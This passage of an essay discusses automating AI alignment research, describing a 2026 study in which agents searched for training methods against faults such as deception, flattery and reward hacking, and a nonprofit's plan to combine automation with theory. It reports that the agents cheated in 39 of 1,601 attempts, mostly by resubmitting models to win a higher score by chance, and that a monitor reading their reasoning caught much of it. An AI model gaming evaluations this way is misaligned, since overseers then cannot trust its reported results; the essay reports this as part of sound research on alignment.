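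Carlsmith is most optimistic about research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. Conceptual research is harder to automate because people often have to judge it by thinking about it, and experts already disagree about which existing work is good. He proposes automating the experimental kind first and using it to improve methods such as scalable oversight, which would then help people judge conceptual work. The plan could still fail because the field is young, with few examples of good research to train on and few experts to give feedback, or because developers may not put in the effort each task requires.

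### What automated researchers achieved in 2026

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested the kind of research that Carlsmith expects to be easiest. They chose ten well-known faults of language models, such as deception, flattery and reward hacking, and had AI agents look for training methods that reduce them:

1. Four agents surveyed the published research on a fault.
2. Five others worked on it in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read the survey and the other agents' results, wrote a short paper proposing a method, and submitted the code to a separate AI monitor for approval.
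3. The agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
4. A separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks. The agents never saw the test questions, and the program rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

The score for each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed. The team combined the scores with a geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average when improvement is uneven. If a method closes 90, 90 and 10 percent of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 63 percent but the geometric mean is 43 percent.

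According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the distance, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not been optimising for. The selected methods nearly always helped in Petri, an automated audit in which a model tries to provoke misbehaviour over several turns.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience proposed methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. But the researchers had at most eight hours and could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Anthropic's announcement compares the agents' 85 percent on deception with 20 percent for people,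 but the human figure is an average over six researchers. The agents' best method did 20 percent better than the best human proposal.

The agents relied heavily on earlier human work. For flattery, 98 percent of their methods built on a technique published in 2023. When the team removed the survey of earlier research, the flattery score fell from 29.4 to 20.7 percent, though this was a single run. People had also created the benchmarks, and agents that optimised only one of them did not find methods that worked more widely. Giving agents a human researcher's idea as a starting point made no difference, but the comparison group had read the same published research. The study is therefore better evidence that early work is useful to AI researchers than that AI researchers make it unnecessary.

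In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, it had reached 65 percent with about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. The comparison covers only the ten faults, and Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same audit that produced the score.

Chen and colleagues chose these faults because they are easy to measure, and name scalable oversight as an example of work that is hard to measure. Anthropic's earlier agents improved a score for weak-to-strong training, but the gains vanished in production. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving argue that automated research is dangerous where people can't judge the results well, because mistakes then go unnoticed. Chen's agents could also try hundreds of ideas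 because each took half an hour to train, but some faults may appear only after an AI system has worked for days. Chen's team expects progress on such faults to be slower and perhaps to fall behind progress in capabilities.

The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, they resubmitted a model to try to get a higher score by chance. The monitor could read the agents' reasoning, which often revealed the cheating, but Anthropic warns that this may not work with later models.

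### A bet on theory and automation

Resolution, a research nonprofit that Irving co-founded, plans to combine automated research with theory. Its founders came from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks learn. They hope to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Resolution has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, of which $108 million is guaranteed. The rest depends on successful hiring and the need for computing power.

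Resolution argues that theory makes automation more useful because it provides a second way to reject bad ideas. Agents can produce far more results than people can check, and a result that has to survive both a proof and an experiment is less likely to be wrong. It also argues that the time is right because AI agents became much better at running experiments in late 2025 and have since begun to contribute to research mathematics. On this account, in terms of the waiting calculation, the tools have recently become fast enough to start.

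Resolution also gives reasons to doubt its plan. Its proofs will concern simplified models of AI systems, so experiments may still find a problem even when a proof is correct. Current models are worse than the best human researchers at judging which theorem to prove or which experiment to run. Resolution is "not confident that automation will work in time", even if the AI systems involved are not trying to deceive anyone. It also admits that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers by hiring people other groups need. The grant shows that a major funder finds the plan credible, but Resolution has not yet shown that theory improves automated research.

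### Which work gains from an early start

The case for starting early is strongest for work that better tools won't speed up much, or that makes the tools more useful when they arrive. Definitions probably meet both conditions. An AI system can search for a proof only after someone has stated what to prove, and Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. Impact penalties still lack a definition of inaction that works outside simulated rooms, and faster computers have not helped. If models soon become good at choosing definitions, the early effort will have saved little, but nobody can count on that.

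It is also worth starting early on known obstacles, especially those that present systems don't yet run into. An agent that optimises scores from today's short debates has no reason to solve the obfuscated arguments problem, but human researchers have already described it precisely enough for theorists to work on.

Data and benchmarks take human labour to produce, and Chen's agents could do little without them. Some of this work goes out of date, as SWE-bench Verified did. Researchers can limit this by keeping part of a test private and by recording experts' reasoning as well as their verdicts.

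Physical tools have the longest unavoidable delays. For chips that meter their own computation, even excellent AI designers would have to wait for factories, security tests and negotiations between governments.

Starting early helps much less with work that consists of trying many variations against a reliable score. Agents can already do this for a few dollars an hour, and many of the best settings will change with the next model. Starting early also helps much less with very large runs of a method that has already passed small tests, unless the question is whether the method works at scale. Detailed checks of a particular system can't begin until it exists, although researchers can practise them on earlier systems.
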